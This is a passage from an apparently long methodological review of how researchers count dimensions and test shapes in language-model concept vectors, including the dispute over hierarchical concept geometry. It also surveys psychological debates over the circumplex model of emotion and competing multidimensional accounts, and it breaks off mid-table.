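The number of interpretable dimensions can also depend on the texts from which researchers extract each concept. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for the 171 emotions in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories written by Apertus and another written by Gemma. At its best layer, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and story set. The second component's correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 with the Apertus stories, but it reached 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other with the Gemma stories. With only the Apertus stories, an analyst might have reported one interpretable dimension instead of two. The team suspects that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal but has not checked.

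**Tokens.** Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over many tokens, while *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used only the last token of each text. A single token is noisier than an average, which tends to raise the number of dimensions found. But averaging can hide a distinction that the model represents only at certain points in a text. The two studies also used different models and emotion lists, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of token choice.

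**Baseline.** A baseline shared by every concept doesn't affect ordinary PCA, which subtracts the mean, but it matters if the analyst skips that step. Suppose each of ten concept vectors is the sum of a unit vector specific to that concept and a shared unit vector for emotion in general, and all eleven unit vectors are perpendicular to each other. Without centering, the first component holds 11/20, or 55%, of the variance, so the space looks much closer to one-dimensional than it is. A baseline that differs between concepts can add dimensions, because the differences between the baselines become part of the concept vectors.

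**Neutral text.** Several teams remove the main components of emotionally neutral text from their vectors. Removing k directions can lower the linear dimension by up to k. But if those directions held a large share of the variance, the remaining variance may be more evenly spread, which would raise the participation ratio. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) warns that this step may discard information about sentiment, and compares results with and without the step.

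In Gemma 2 27B, the step removed 18% of the variance but changed little else. The valence correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the arousal correlation from 0.62 to 0.67. The step had a much larger effect on vectors that Hollowell built from the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer runs. In the 2B and 9B models, the first component's correlation with valence rose from below 0.08 to about 0.5, but the arousal correlation, already weak, fell further.

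**Layer.** For the same words and stories in Gemma 2 27B, the first component holds 43% of the variance at layer 10 and 27% at layer 31. The participation ratio at layer 10 can therefore be at most 1/0.43², or 5.4, while the measured ratio at layer 31 is 8.4.

Results can differ even between neighboring layers. Hollowell reads each model two-thirds of the way through, which in the 2B model falls between layers 17 and 18. The arousal correlation is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, a difference nearly as large as the one between the 2B and 27B models. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that with the Apertus stories, the first component's correlation with valence peaked and then fell close to zero a few layers later, by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions remained similar, so they infer that the model still represented valence, but no longer along the first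 component.

### Resampling the concepts

Analysts can estimate how much a result depends on the particular texts or concepts by bootstrapping. They draw random samples from the data, with replacement, and repeat the analysis on each. Many resample only the texts. When Hollowell resampled the stories for Gemma 2 27B, the arousal correlation of 0.67 had a standard deviation of 0.01. When Hollowell instead resampled the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the 95% interval ran from 0.48 to 0.80. Resampling only the stories would have missed nearly all the uncertainty, which came from the choice of emotions.

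Drawing concepts with replacement distorts a count of dimensions, because a concept drawn twice acts as a perfect synonym of itself. If ten draws from ten unrelated concepts include one concept three times, that concept produces a component with 30% of the variance. Random subsets without repeats avoid this problem.

Neither method corrects a biased list. If we draw ten of the 19 concepts in the earlier example, about five will be synonyms for fear. The first component then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/10, or 42%, of the variance, close to the 43% for the full list. The result looks stable because the subsets share the full list's bias. Hollowell similarly notes that psychologists selected the 45 rated emotions, so resampling shows how well a result holds across those emotions but not whether it extends to others.

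An analyst can also keep only one word from each group of near-synonyms, which would restore the ten equal components in the example. This requires a cutoff for how similar two words may be, and a low cutoff would merge emotions that the model distinguishes. Repeating the analysis on lists that other researchers compiled for other purposes needs no cutoff. The personality studies similarly compiled a new list for each language, though their shared rules about which words to exclude still affected what they found.

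## Would the same shape appear in random or untrained vectors?

Even a good list of concepts can produce a shape that almost any set of vectors would form. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so we learn nothing about a model from finding that three concepts form one. Parallel analysis checks for this problem in eigenvalues. For shapes, researchers have used several controls, and in a dispute over how a language model represents animals, these led to opposite conclusions.

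### Right angles and simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how Gemma 2B represents categories such as "animal" and subcategories such as "mammal" and "bird". They used the model's unembedding vectors, which are fixed parameters and not activations. Gemma has one for each of its 256,000 tokens, with 2,048 coordinates, and uses them to choose the next token:

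probability of token y ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

where λ is the final activation for the text so far and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector.

Park and colleagues first whitened these vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Whitening centers the vectors, then stretches or shrinks the space until every direction has a variance of 1. In the earlier example of four emotions, the eigenvalues were 9 and 1, so whitening divides positions on the first component by 3. Happy and sad move from ±4.24 to ±1.41, and the four emotions form a square. Whitening was meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular.

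In this space, the vector for "animal" should have the same inner product with every animal word. Otherwise, steering toward animals would also make "dog" more or less likely relative to "eagle". Park and colleagues prove that if such vectors exist, then

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

where ℓ is a concept's vector. What distinguishes mammals from other animals is therefore at right angles to what all animals share. They also reported that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more corners. A simplex with four corners is a tetrahedron, and one with k corners has k − 1 dimensions. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

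### Why nonsense categories gave the same pictures

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in 2024, and again in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each of about 100 unrelated words, and on categories of emotion words. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training. The plots looked much the same. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites.

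Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors is a sum of n products, one for each coordinate, and each product is as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, so the sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 2,048 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of perpendicular.

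Random points also form a simplex. Each new point almost certainly lies outside the line, plane or larger flat space that contains the earlier ones, until the points span all the dimensions. Five categories in 2,048 dimensions will therefore form a simplex whether or not the categories are meaningful.

The plots look tidy because they show the same words that were used to compute the concept vectors. Suppose a category has 100 words, each represented by a random vector with a squared length of 2,048, and its concept vector is their average. The average has a squared length of about 20. Its inner product with each of the 100 words is also about 20, because each word is part of the average, while its inner product with any other word is close to zero. Dividing these inner products by 20 puts members near 1 and other words near 0, with a spread of about 0.2 in both groups. The category separates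 clearly from the rest of the vocabulary, although its words have nothing in common.

Whitening can strengthen these effects. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening generally makes their vectors equally long and equally far apart, wherever they were before. Any invented hierarchy then has the predicted right angles. In an example adapted from Golechha and colleagues, the tokens a to f are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. The average for blegg is m = (a + b + c)/3, and the average for lant is a. Since m · a = 1/3 and m · m = 1/3, m · (a − m) = 0, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to m.

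Gemma's vocabulary has 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening cannot force them all apart in this way. But whitening 171 emotion vectors using their own covariance would almost always give 170 equal eigenvalues, and therefore a participation ratio of 170, for any model.

### What survived the shuffled controls

Kiho Park replied that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. They had plotted joy words in a plane defined by the vectors for sadness and for emotion in general. When Park estimated vectors for both joy and sadness, their cosine similarity was 0.22, ten times the standard deviation expected by chance, so they were neither perpendicular nor opposite. This is plausible, since both words name emotions and can complete many of the same sentences. The cosine similarity also depends on the baseline. If we subtracted the average of the two vectors from each, they would point in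 exactly opposite directions.

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a revised paper added several. One of them pairs each concept with a random parent instead of its real one. If near-perpendicularity were the whole explanation, the right angles should have survived, but they disappeared. This is because the predicted right angle is between the parent and the child minus the parent. When the child and parent are perpendicular vectors of equal length, that angle is 135 degrees.

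Another baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words but keeps the word lists. The list for a child concept might now hold the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent's list might add "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained because the child's words are all on the parent's list, which makes the calculation the same as for blegg and lant. The critics were therefore right that this test, as first run, could not distinguish a real hierarchy from a nonsensical one.

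Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones. A calculation that assumes perpendicular random vectors and a category with twice as many words as its subcategory gives about −0.24, close to the shuffled result. Real categories avoid this shift because their words have something in common, so different samples of animal words have similar averages. The words left out of the estimate confirm this, since their average position on the vector for their own category was near 1, but near 0 when the vectors were shuffled.

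The right angles between real categories therefore require more than high dimensionality and nested lists. Vectors for related categories, such as mammal and bird, were also similar to each other, while the shuffled ones were not. But the right angles disappear without whitening, and Park and colleagues say that their whitening method works only for the final layer, so we can't assume that emotion vectors from a middle layer would also be at right angles.

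The paper also reports that adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to an activation raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1, but changes the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the log-odds are inner products with the same unembedding vectors, so the result largely follows from their geometry.

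The simplex claim fared worse. A poster for the original version, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, stated it as a numbered theorem, while the revised paper proves it in an appendix. The abstract of the conference version by Park and colleagues describes categories as polytopes instead. The paper defines a category's polytope as the convex hull of its concept vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Every set of points has a convex hull, so no experiment could show that a category lacks a polytope.

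### Does a match with text statistics explain a shape away?

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces the structure that survived to how often words appear near each other. "Tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism", which is one step further from "tree" in WordNet. In the paper's fitted formula, co-occurrence beyond chance falls by about 70% with each step.

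They prove that in a symmetrical hierarchy, word embeddings learned from such co-occurrences have components that divide the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. For a hierarchy of seven words, the fitted formula gives the plant–animal component about 1.5 times as much variance as the bird–fish component. With or without whitening, Gemma's unembedding vectors followed the predicted pattern much more closely than vectors with shuffled labels did.

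Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors computed only from the fitted formula. The difference between the child and parent vectors was again nearly perpendicular to the parent vector, and using random parents again removed the effect. Co-occurrence alone can therefore produce the nearly right angles that survived the shuffled controls.

This does not make the right angles an artifact, and Nava and Wyart call the geometry "real and robust". If random words produced a shape, the analysis would find it almost anywhere, but when text statistics produce it, as they do for the circle of months, the model has learned something true about its training data. Nava and Wyart go beyond their evidence, though, when they write that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their theory shows that co-occurrence is sufficient in simple word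 embeddings, but other factors could still influence a language model during training.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports structure that word embeddings do not account for. The researchers placed about 300 words in the same short prompts, such as one about a typical situation involving the word, and measured how similarly different language models arranged them. The models' arrangements resembled one another more than they resembled those of Word2Vec and GloVe, two standard sets of word embeddings. The similarity also fell when the researchers shuffled which words appeared in which prompts.

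Hu and colleagues conclude that the models share more than "distributional habit", meaning patterns in how people use words. Their comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe, which reflect only which words occur near each other, rules out simple co-occurrence as a full explanation. It doesn't rule out other statistics of text that language models learn from, such as word order and longer contexts.

### Surrogate data in neuroscience

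Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with recordings of many neurons. During a movement, for example, activity in the motor cortex seems to rotate through a low-dimensional space. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham asked whether such patterns are an expected by-product of three simpler features of the data: each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, neurons correlate with one another, and similar movements produce similar activity.

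The method treats neural recordings as a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions. The analyst calculates the averages and covariances along each of the three, then generates random tables, called surrogates, that match them. The analyst looks for rotations in the real data and in every surrogate, and counts the real rotations as a new finding only if they are stronger than the surrogates' rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 surrogates. Its surrogates kept the covariances across neurons, times and conditions, but not the interactions among the three that rotation requires.

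That study also found that rotations which passed the test in the full set of neurons failed it in a smaller sample with only as many neurons as there were muscle and movement signals. A failure may therefore mean only that there were too few signals.

Researchers could build a similar table for a language model from emotions, story topics and activation coordinates. But surrogates that matched the covariances between emotions would be a poor test of whether emotions form a circle. Those covariances determine the principal components, so the circle would tend to reappear in the surrogates even if it were a real feature of the model. The method is better suited to testing claims about interactions, such as whether the arrangement of emotions changes across topics in an organized way.

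### Which control answers which question?

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What it means if the shape remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word lists | the trained vectors | meaningful categories | the shape does not depend on the categories' meaning |
| Shuffled labels | the vectors, and the size and nesting of the lists | the link between words and vectors | the method or the overall spread of the vectors produces it |
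| Untrained network | the architecture and the input texts | everything the model learned | training is not necessary for it |
| Word embeddings | which words occur near each other | word order and wider context | co-occurrence is enough to produce it |
| Matched surrogates | averages and covariances | interactions beyond them | it may be a by-product of simpler features |

For unembedding vectors, shuffling the labels and using an untrained model are nearly the same control, because random unembedding vectors have no connection to the words. For activations, the two controls can give different results. An untrained network would still tend to produce similar activations for emotion stories with similar vocabulary, so stories about fear and joy might form separate groups. Shuffling the emotion labels among the stories would remove those groups. If a shape disappears under shuffling but is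 equally clear in an untrained network, it comes from the wording of the stories and is not evidence that the model has learned anything about emotions.

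## Is human emotion arranged in a circle?

When researchers find valence and arousal in a language model, they often compare the result with the circumplex model of affect, which the psychologist James Russell proposed for human beings in 1980. "Affect" is a general term for emotions, moods and other pleasant or unpleasant feelings. At the time, most psychologists who had factor-analyzed people's reports of their feelings counted between six and twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that two dimensions were enough, and that feelings lie around a circle in this order:

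| 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasure | excitement | arousal | distress | displeasure | depression | sleepiness | relaxation |

The idea already had some support. In 1952, Harold Schlosberg derived a circle from the mistakes people made when naming the emotions in photographs of faces. Several teams later showed people pairs of facial expressions and asked how similar the two were, and multidimensional scaling of the answers gave much the same two dimensions.

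### Four arrangements of 28 words

Russell chose 28 words, including "happy", "tense", "gloomy" and "calm", and asked 36 students to sort them into the eight categories above. The students also arranged the categories in a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order.

To locate a word, Russell treated each category as an arrow pointing at its predicted angle and averaged the arrows that the students had chosen. For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, eight excitement, two arousal and five contentment (the category at 315°). The average is therefore

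horizontal: (21 + 8 × 0.71 + 5 × 0.71) / 36 = 0.84

vertical: (2 + 8 × 0.71 − 5 × 0.71) / 36 = 0.11

which puts "happy" at 7.8° and 0.85 from the center. All 28 words lay between 0.71 and 0.97 from the center, and they spread most of the way around.

The circle comes partly from the method itself. A word every student puts in one category lands exactly on the edge, and a word they split evenly between two neighboring categories lands 0.92 of the way from the center to the edge. Agreement among the students is therefore enough to put a word near the edge.

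The next task did not have this weakness. Russell asked 34 students who had never taken a psychology course to sort the words into groups of similar feelings. Multidimensional scaling, which does not assume a circle, fitted these similarities badly with one dimension (a misfit of 0.288), much better with two (0.073), and only slightly better again with three (0.053). The third arrangement came from people who had rated each word for pleasure and arousal. Each of the three arrangements accounted for 94–95% of the variance in each of the others. This agreement made the model persuasive because the arrangements came from different tasks, people and mathematics.

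To study feelings rather than words, Russell then had 343 students rate how well each word described how they had felt so far that day. The first two principal components again arranged the words roughly in a circle, but they explained only 45.8% of the variance. Three more components had eigenvalues above 1 and together added 13.1%. The Kaiser rule therefore gives five dimensions, while Russell saw a clear bend in the scree plot after two. The empirical Kaiser criterion would also give five, because its threshold falls to its minimum of 1 by the third component.

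Russell showed that the five were related by treating them as variables and analyzing them together. Two components accounted for 70.3% of their variance, although two out of five would account for 40% even if the variables were uncorrelated. Russell attributed the rest of the variance in the students' reports to random error, habits in using rating scales, and beliefs about the causes or consequences of a feeling, such as whether one is in control.

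### Core affect

The circle puts fear and anger almost side by side, though few people would confuse them. Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett later dealt with this by separating emotions from what they call core affect. Russell (2023) describes core affect as a bodily state that is "consciously accessible as simply feeling good or bad, energized or enervated". An episode of fear also includes something to be afraid of, a judgment about it, an urge to act and an awareness of being afraid. Fear and anger can therefore share a core affect while differing in all these other components.

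In this form, the theory no longer implies that two numbers are enough to identify an emotion. It is also harder to refute, because if a study finds a third dimension, a defender can assign it to the rest of the episode, as Russell had already done with the sense of control. Studies that find more than two dimensions therefore count against a two-dimensional account of emotion, but not necessarily against core affect.

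### What must be true of a circumplex?

Emotions could vary along two dimensions without forming a circle. *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure* (Acton and Revelle, 2004) lists the other requirements for a circle. Every emotion must lie at the same distance from the center, so the two dimensions together explain the same share of each emotion's variance. The emotions must spread around the circle without bunching near the axes, and in the strictest form the gaps between them are equal. No pair of axes may describe the emotions better than any other pair.

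A circumplex also predicts how the correlation between two emotions falls as the angle θ between them grows. If the two dimensions explain half of each emotion's variance and the other half is unrelated between emotions, the correlation is 0.5 × cos θ. It is 0.35 at 45°, zero at 90° and −0.5 for opposites.

Psychologists have mostly checked for a circle with what Acton and Revelle call the "eyeball test", plotting the variables on two factors and seeing whether the result looks round. But four tight clusters at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° would also be equally far from the center, even with gaps between them, and the plot doesn't show variation along other components.

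One of Acton and Revelle's own tests checks whether a total computed from the words' coordinates changes as the axes rotate. Suppose eight words lie at a distance of 1 from the center. At each rotation, the analyst squares every word's two coordinates, takes the variance of the two squares, and adds up the variances. A word on an axis has squares of 1 and 0 and contributes 0.5, while a word halfway between the axes has squares of 0.5 and 0.5 and contributes 0. If the words are evenly spaced, the total is 2 at every rotation. If they form four evenly spaced clusters of two, the total is 4 when the axes run through the clusters and 0 when the axes run halfway between the clusters.

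Acton and Revelle tried ten such measures on 384 artificial datasets, half of them circular and half clustered. Five were useless. Another, which compares the points' distances from the center, distinguished a circle from an oval but not from four clusters, so an analyst needs more than one measure.

Michael Browne took a different approach in 1992 and fitted a circle directly to the correlations. In this model, the correlation between words i and j is

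zᵢzⱼ × (b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ cos 2θ + …)

where θ is the angle between the words, each z measures how closely a word follows the circular pattern, and the b's are non-negative and add up to 1. A computer program estimates all these values and reports how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones. The analyst can then require all the z's to be equal, or all the gaps, and see how much worse the fit becomes. Fabrigar, Visser and Browne explained the method to personality and social psychologists in 1997.

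*Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis*, which applied the model to people's life goals, points out that the model tests a more specific hypothesis than multidimensional scaling does. The paper's results also show that whether the model fits can depend on the measure used. Most measures indicated a good fit, but the RMSEA was 0.104, about twice the limit that Preacher and colleagues used.

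Browne's cosines are the waves that appear in any circular table of similarities, so the words need more than two linear dimensions if b₂ is above zero. A good fit is therefore evidence that emotions have a circular order, but not that two components are enough. Acton and Revelle add that Browne's test does not check whether all rotations are equally good.

The choice of test has reversed at least one conclusion. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, describe a set of personality scales that had repeatedly looked circular under early methods. One team then used general structural equation modeling and concluded that the scales were not an ideal circumplex, but another used Browne's method and found that they met its requirements very well.

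### How well does the circle fit published data?

Remington, Fabrigar and Visser (2000), in *Reexamining the circumplex model of affect*, applied a model designed for circumplexes to 47 correlation matrices from published studies. The fit was typically acceptable, and opposite feelings usually had strong negative correlations. Both results varied widely across studies, and differences in method explained only part of the variation. The team also checked whether each feeling was where the theory places it, using ten matrices from relatively well-designed studies, and found "mixed support".

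Yik (2009), in *Studying affect among the Chinese*, cites this work as "strong empirical support" for the circular structure. That description fits the evidence for a circular order but not the evidence for particular positions. Words can be in the right order but at the wrong angles, as happened in Russell's own data. His theory puts depression at 225°, halfway between displeasure and low arousal, but in the students' reports of their feelings, "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" lay closer to pure displeasure than they did in the word-sorting tasks.

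### Which axes?

In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalyzed earlier studies of mood and proposed different axes for the same plane. One axis, Positive Affect, runs from excited and elated to dull and sluggish. The other, Negative Affect, runs from distressed and nervous to calm and relaxed. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that these are Russell's axes turned by 45 degrees and that the two models are complementary. Neither model can therefore fit the data better than the other.

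The case for the new axes rests on other evidence. According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, Watson and Tellegen drew them through the densest clusters of words. Meyer and Shack found that positive affect shares a dimension with extraversion, and negative affect with neuroticism, whether people report a passing mood or how they usually feel. The link to personality is the stronger argument, because the density of words depends on which words the researcher chose. The density argument also conflicts with the strict circumplex, which requires evenly spaced words and so leaves no clusters to draw the axes through.

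The names "positive affect" and "negative affect" caused lasting confusion. Excitement and distress are 90 degrees apart on Russell's circle, so the model predicts no correlation between them. Happiness lies between the two axes and neither axis measures it, but a reader who learns that "positive affect" and "negative affect" are uncorrelated may conclude that happiness and sadness are independent. Watson and Tellegen later renamed the axes Positive Activation and Negative Activation.

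### Are happiness and sadness opposites?

Some studies found weak correlations even between direct opposites such as happiness and sadness. This would be a serious problem for the circle, which requires opposites to have the most negative correlations. Green, Goldman and Salovey argued in 1993 that measurement error could produce these weak correlations.

For example, suppose that happiness and sadness each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of −0.9. If random error adds 0.5 to the variance of each rating, the observed correlation weakens to −0.9/1.5, or −0.6. People also differ in how readily they choose high numbers, whatever the question. If this habit adds another 0.5 to the variance of each rating, it also adds 0.5 to their covariance, and the correlation becomes (−0.9 + 0.5)/2, or −0.2, which makes the two feelings look nearly independent.

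Green, Goldman and Salovey asked about the same moods in several formats and used a factor model to separate what the formats had in common from the errors specific to each. After this correction, the correlation between opposite moods in their first study was −0.84. Feldman Barrett and Russell note that Meddis and Russell had already warned in the 1970s that an observed correlation may differ from the true one.

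The correction is only as accurate as the assumed model of the errors. A strong negative correlation also doesn't rule out occasional mixed feelings, which a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant cannot record. *How are you feeling? (2013)* reports that the choice of scale also affects how the ratings relate to arousal. Valence was largely separate from arousal when people used one such scale, but when they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to arousal.

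### Does arousal rise with the strength of a feeling?

If arousal is high whenever a feeling is strongly pleasant or unpleasant, a plot of arousal against valence forms a V. The correlation between the two can still be zero, because the arms of the V slope in opposite directions. Psychologists had offered near-zero correlations as evidence of independence, but these could not rule out a V. On a complete circle, the strength of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling does not predict whether arousal is high or low, because every point in the upper half has a counterpart with the same valence in the lower half.

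Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, compared these possibilities in eight datasets with between 80 and 1,417 participants. Their basic model of the V was

arousal = a + b × |valence| + error

and other versions allowed the arms to differ in slope or starting height. Some version of the V fitted best in seven of the eight datasets, which covered reactions to photographs and paintings, current feelings, remembered emotions and daily life.

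The V was weak, however. It explained 34% of the variance in the average ratings of 956 photographs, but only 6% in people's current feelings and 1% in each of two studies that prompted people to report their feelings throughout the day. The photographs may also have exaggerated the V, because a collection with few scenes that are both calm and very pleasant will produce one regardless of who rates it. The V was absent from only one of the eight datasets, which used 16 photographs chosen to cover the whole plane. Individuals also differed so much that almost every possible relation between valence and arousal occurred in someone.

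Rubin and Talarico (2009), in *A comparison of dimensional models of emotion*, found a clearer advantage for the V. They asked separate groups of 40 students to rate the valence and intensity of 30 emotion words, 30 typical events (such as attending a funeral) or 30 of their own memories. They drew a circle and a V on a seven-by-seven grid, each covering 28 of the 49 squares, so random ratings would fall on each shape 57% of the time.

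| What students rated | Ratings on the V | Ratings on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | 73% | 56% |
| Typical events | 78% | 57% |
| Own memories | 81% | 57% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Russell. The circle on the grid has an empty center, so every mild feeling counts against it, but Russell had written that a disk would be a better image because moderate feelings fall toward the middle. Intensity also differs from arousal, since a person can feel intensely lonely without being aroused. When Rubin and Talarico repeated the study with ratings of arousal, the V still fit better than the circle, but by a smaller margin.

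Rubin and Talarico's results for intense feelings do not depend on the empty center. If emotions formed a circle, some intense feelings would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Rubin and Talarico included words such as "astonished" and "aroused" to find these feelings, but students seldom rated a feeling as both intense and neutral. A reanalysis of published word ratings suggests why these words can still appear at the top of a circle. If half the raters consider a word very pleasant and the other half very unpleasant, its average rating is neutral even though no one rated it neutral.

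### Words or feelings?

Some of these studies concern what emotion words mean, and others what people feel.

| Study | What people judged | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, first three arrangements | 28 words | meaning |
| Russell, fourth arrangement | their own feelings that day | feeling |
| Green, Goldman and Salovey | their own mood | feeling |
| Remington and colleagues | affective states, in published studies | feeling |
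| Rubin and Talarico | words and typical events; personal memories | meaning; remembered feeling |
| Kuppens and colleagues | their reactions, current feelings and memories | feeling |

Even the studies of feeling rely on words or rating scales, so the structure they find could come partly from language. Psychologists had already debated this about personality, where some claimed that the factors in people's self-ratings merely reflected which trait words they considered similar. Russell accepted that self-reported emotions are connected to the meanings of emotion words, but he argued that this is because people use their concepts of emotion to interpret their own state before they experience it as a feeling. Meaning and feeling should therefore have the same structure.

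The data only partly support this. The correlation between pleasure and arousal was 0.03 across the 28 words but 0.36 across the 343 students' reports. Russell's explanation is that self-reports also depend on how often each state occurs. The students reported more boredom than anger and more delight than tranquility, which is enough to make arousal rise with pleasure even if the two are unrelated in meaning. The circle and the V are compatible because words can mark positions all around a plane, even though people spend most of their time in only some parts of it.

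Hollowell tested Gemma's valence and arousal axes against human ratings of words. A match is therefore evidence that the model arranges emotion concepts the way people arrange the meanings of those words, but it does not show that the arrangement matches the structure of human feeling.

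## Why did other studies of emotion find four dimensions, or 27 categories?

Many psychologists never accepted that two dimensions are enough to describe emotion. The best-known alternative is Paul Ekman's discrete-emotion view, which treats emotions as distinct kinds rather than points on a few continuous scales. In this view, as *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* describes it, each emotion is an innate package of facial expression, bodily changes and subjective experience that is the same in every culture. The usual six are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. In one of Ekman's studies with Wallace Friesen, people read a story about one of these emotions and chose the face that matched it.

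Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner defend a newer version. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Keltner, Brooks and Cowen describe more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend together, with no sharp boundaries between them. They still treat categories such as fear and awe as more basic than valence and arousal.

Both versions include the objection that valence and arousal barely distinguish fear from anger. Defenders of core affect attribute that difference to the rest of the emotional episode, so the disagreement is partly about what the word "emotion" covers, and it affects which questions researchers ask.

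### Four dimensions in the meaning of emotion words

*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* (Fontaine et al., 2007) collected judgments, in three languages, of how well 144 features apply to emotion words. The features covered subjective feelings and five other components of emotion: how a person appraises an event, changes in the body, outward expressions, urges to act, and attempts to regulate the emotion.

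Representing the similarities among the words took four dimensions, in order of importance: pleasantness, potency or control, arousal, and unpredictability. Potency helps separate anger from fear, because an angry person typically feels more powerful than a frightened one. Unpredictability distinguishes surprise from the other emotions. Because arousal came third, a plot of the two most important dimensions would show pleasantness and potency instead of Russell's plane.

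In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) list a later study led by Fontaine that used 68 features and speakers of English, French or Indonesian. That study again found four dimensions, which Lin and colleagues label valence, power, arousal and novelty.

Fontaine and colleagues count appraisals, such as the sense of control, as part of the emotion, whereas Russell had separated them from the feeling itself. Control can show up as a large dimension in a questionnaire with many items about appraisal, but a list of adjectives for momentary feelings may contain almost nothing that varies along that dimension.

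### Evidence from the brain

Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, studied brain activity instead of ratings. They used short stories written to represent 20 emotions, and looked at the brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. They then compared several descriptions of the emotions, including valence and arousal, basic emotions, and abstract features of the events in the stories.

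Each description predicts which emotions should produce similar patterns of activity. For example, fear and anger should produce similar patterns if the regions tracked only valence and arousal, but different ones if they tracked features such as whether somebody was to blame. The event features matched the activity best, and Skerry and Saxe conclude that valence and arousal cannot account for the patterns.

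This comparison ranks the descriptions but does not show how many dimensions there are, because many of the event features may vary together. It also concerns what people know about others' emotions, which may be organized differently from their own feelings.

*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports evidence for a two-dimensional map in another region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Participants rated faces and phrases for valence and arousal, which gave each one a position in a plane. The researchers then calculated the direction from one stimulus to another and tested whether the brain's response rose and fell six times as that direction turned through a full circle, as it does with the direction of movement when grid cells map physical space. This pattern is evidence that a region uses the plane, but it does not rule out further dimensions, and different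 regions may represent emotion in different amounts of detail.

### How Cowen and Keltner counted to 27

The largest count comes from Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*. They took 34 emotions from the lists of prominent theorists and gathered 2,185 short clips by searching the internet for videos likely to evoke them. One group of participants watched 30 clips each and answered yes or no to each of the 34 categories. A second group watched 12 clips each and rated them on 14 scales, including valence, arousal and safety. A third group described their feelings in their own words.

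Cowen and Keltner counted dimensions using split-half canonical correlation analysis. They first divided the people who watched each video into two halves and calculated what percentage of each half chose each category. This produced two tables, each with 2,185 rows (one per video) and 34 columns (one per category).

The analysis then finds a weighted sum of the columns in each table, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the videos. One such sum might give positive weights to joy and amusement and negative weights to fear and horror. Next, it finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, then a third, up to a maximum of 34. The number of dimensions is the number of pairs whose correlation is too high to be due to chance. Because 34 weights can be chosen on each side, the best pair would have a correlation of about 0.25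 even in pure noise, and the test has to allow for this.

An example with two categories shows how this differs from PCA. Suppose videos that evoke fear usually evoke horror too, but viewers agree about a small difference between the two emotions. The error variance in each half is 0.02 in both directions.

| Direction | True variance | Share of true variance | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
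| Fear and horror together | 2.0 | 95% | 2.0/2.02 = 0.99 |
| Fear minus horror | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1/0.12 = 0.83 |

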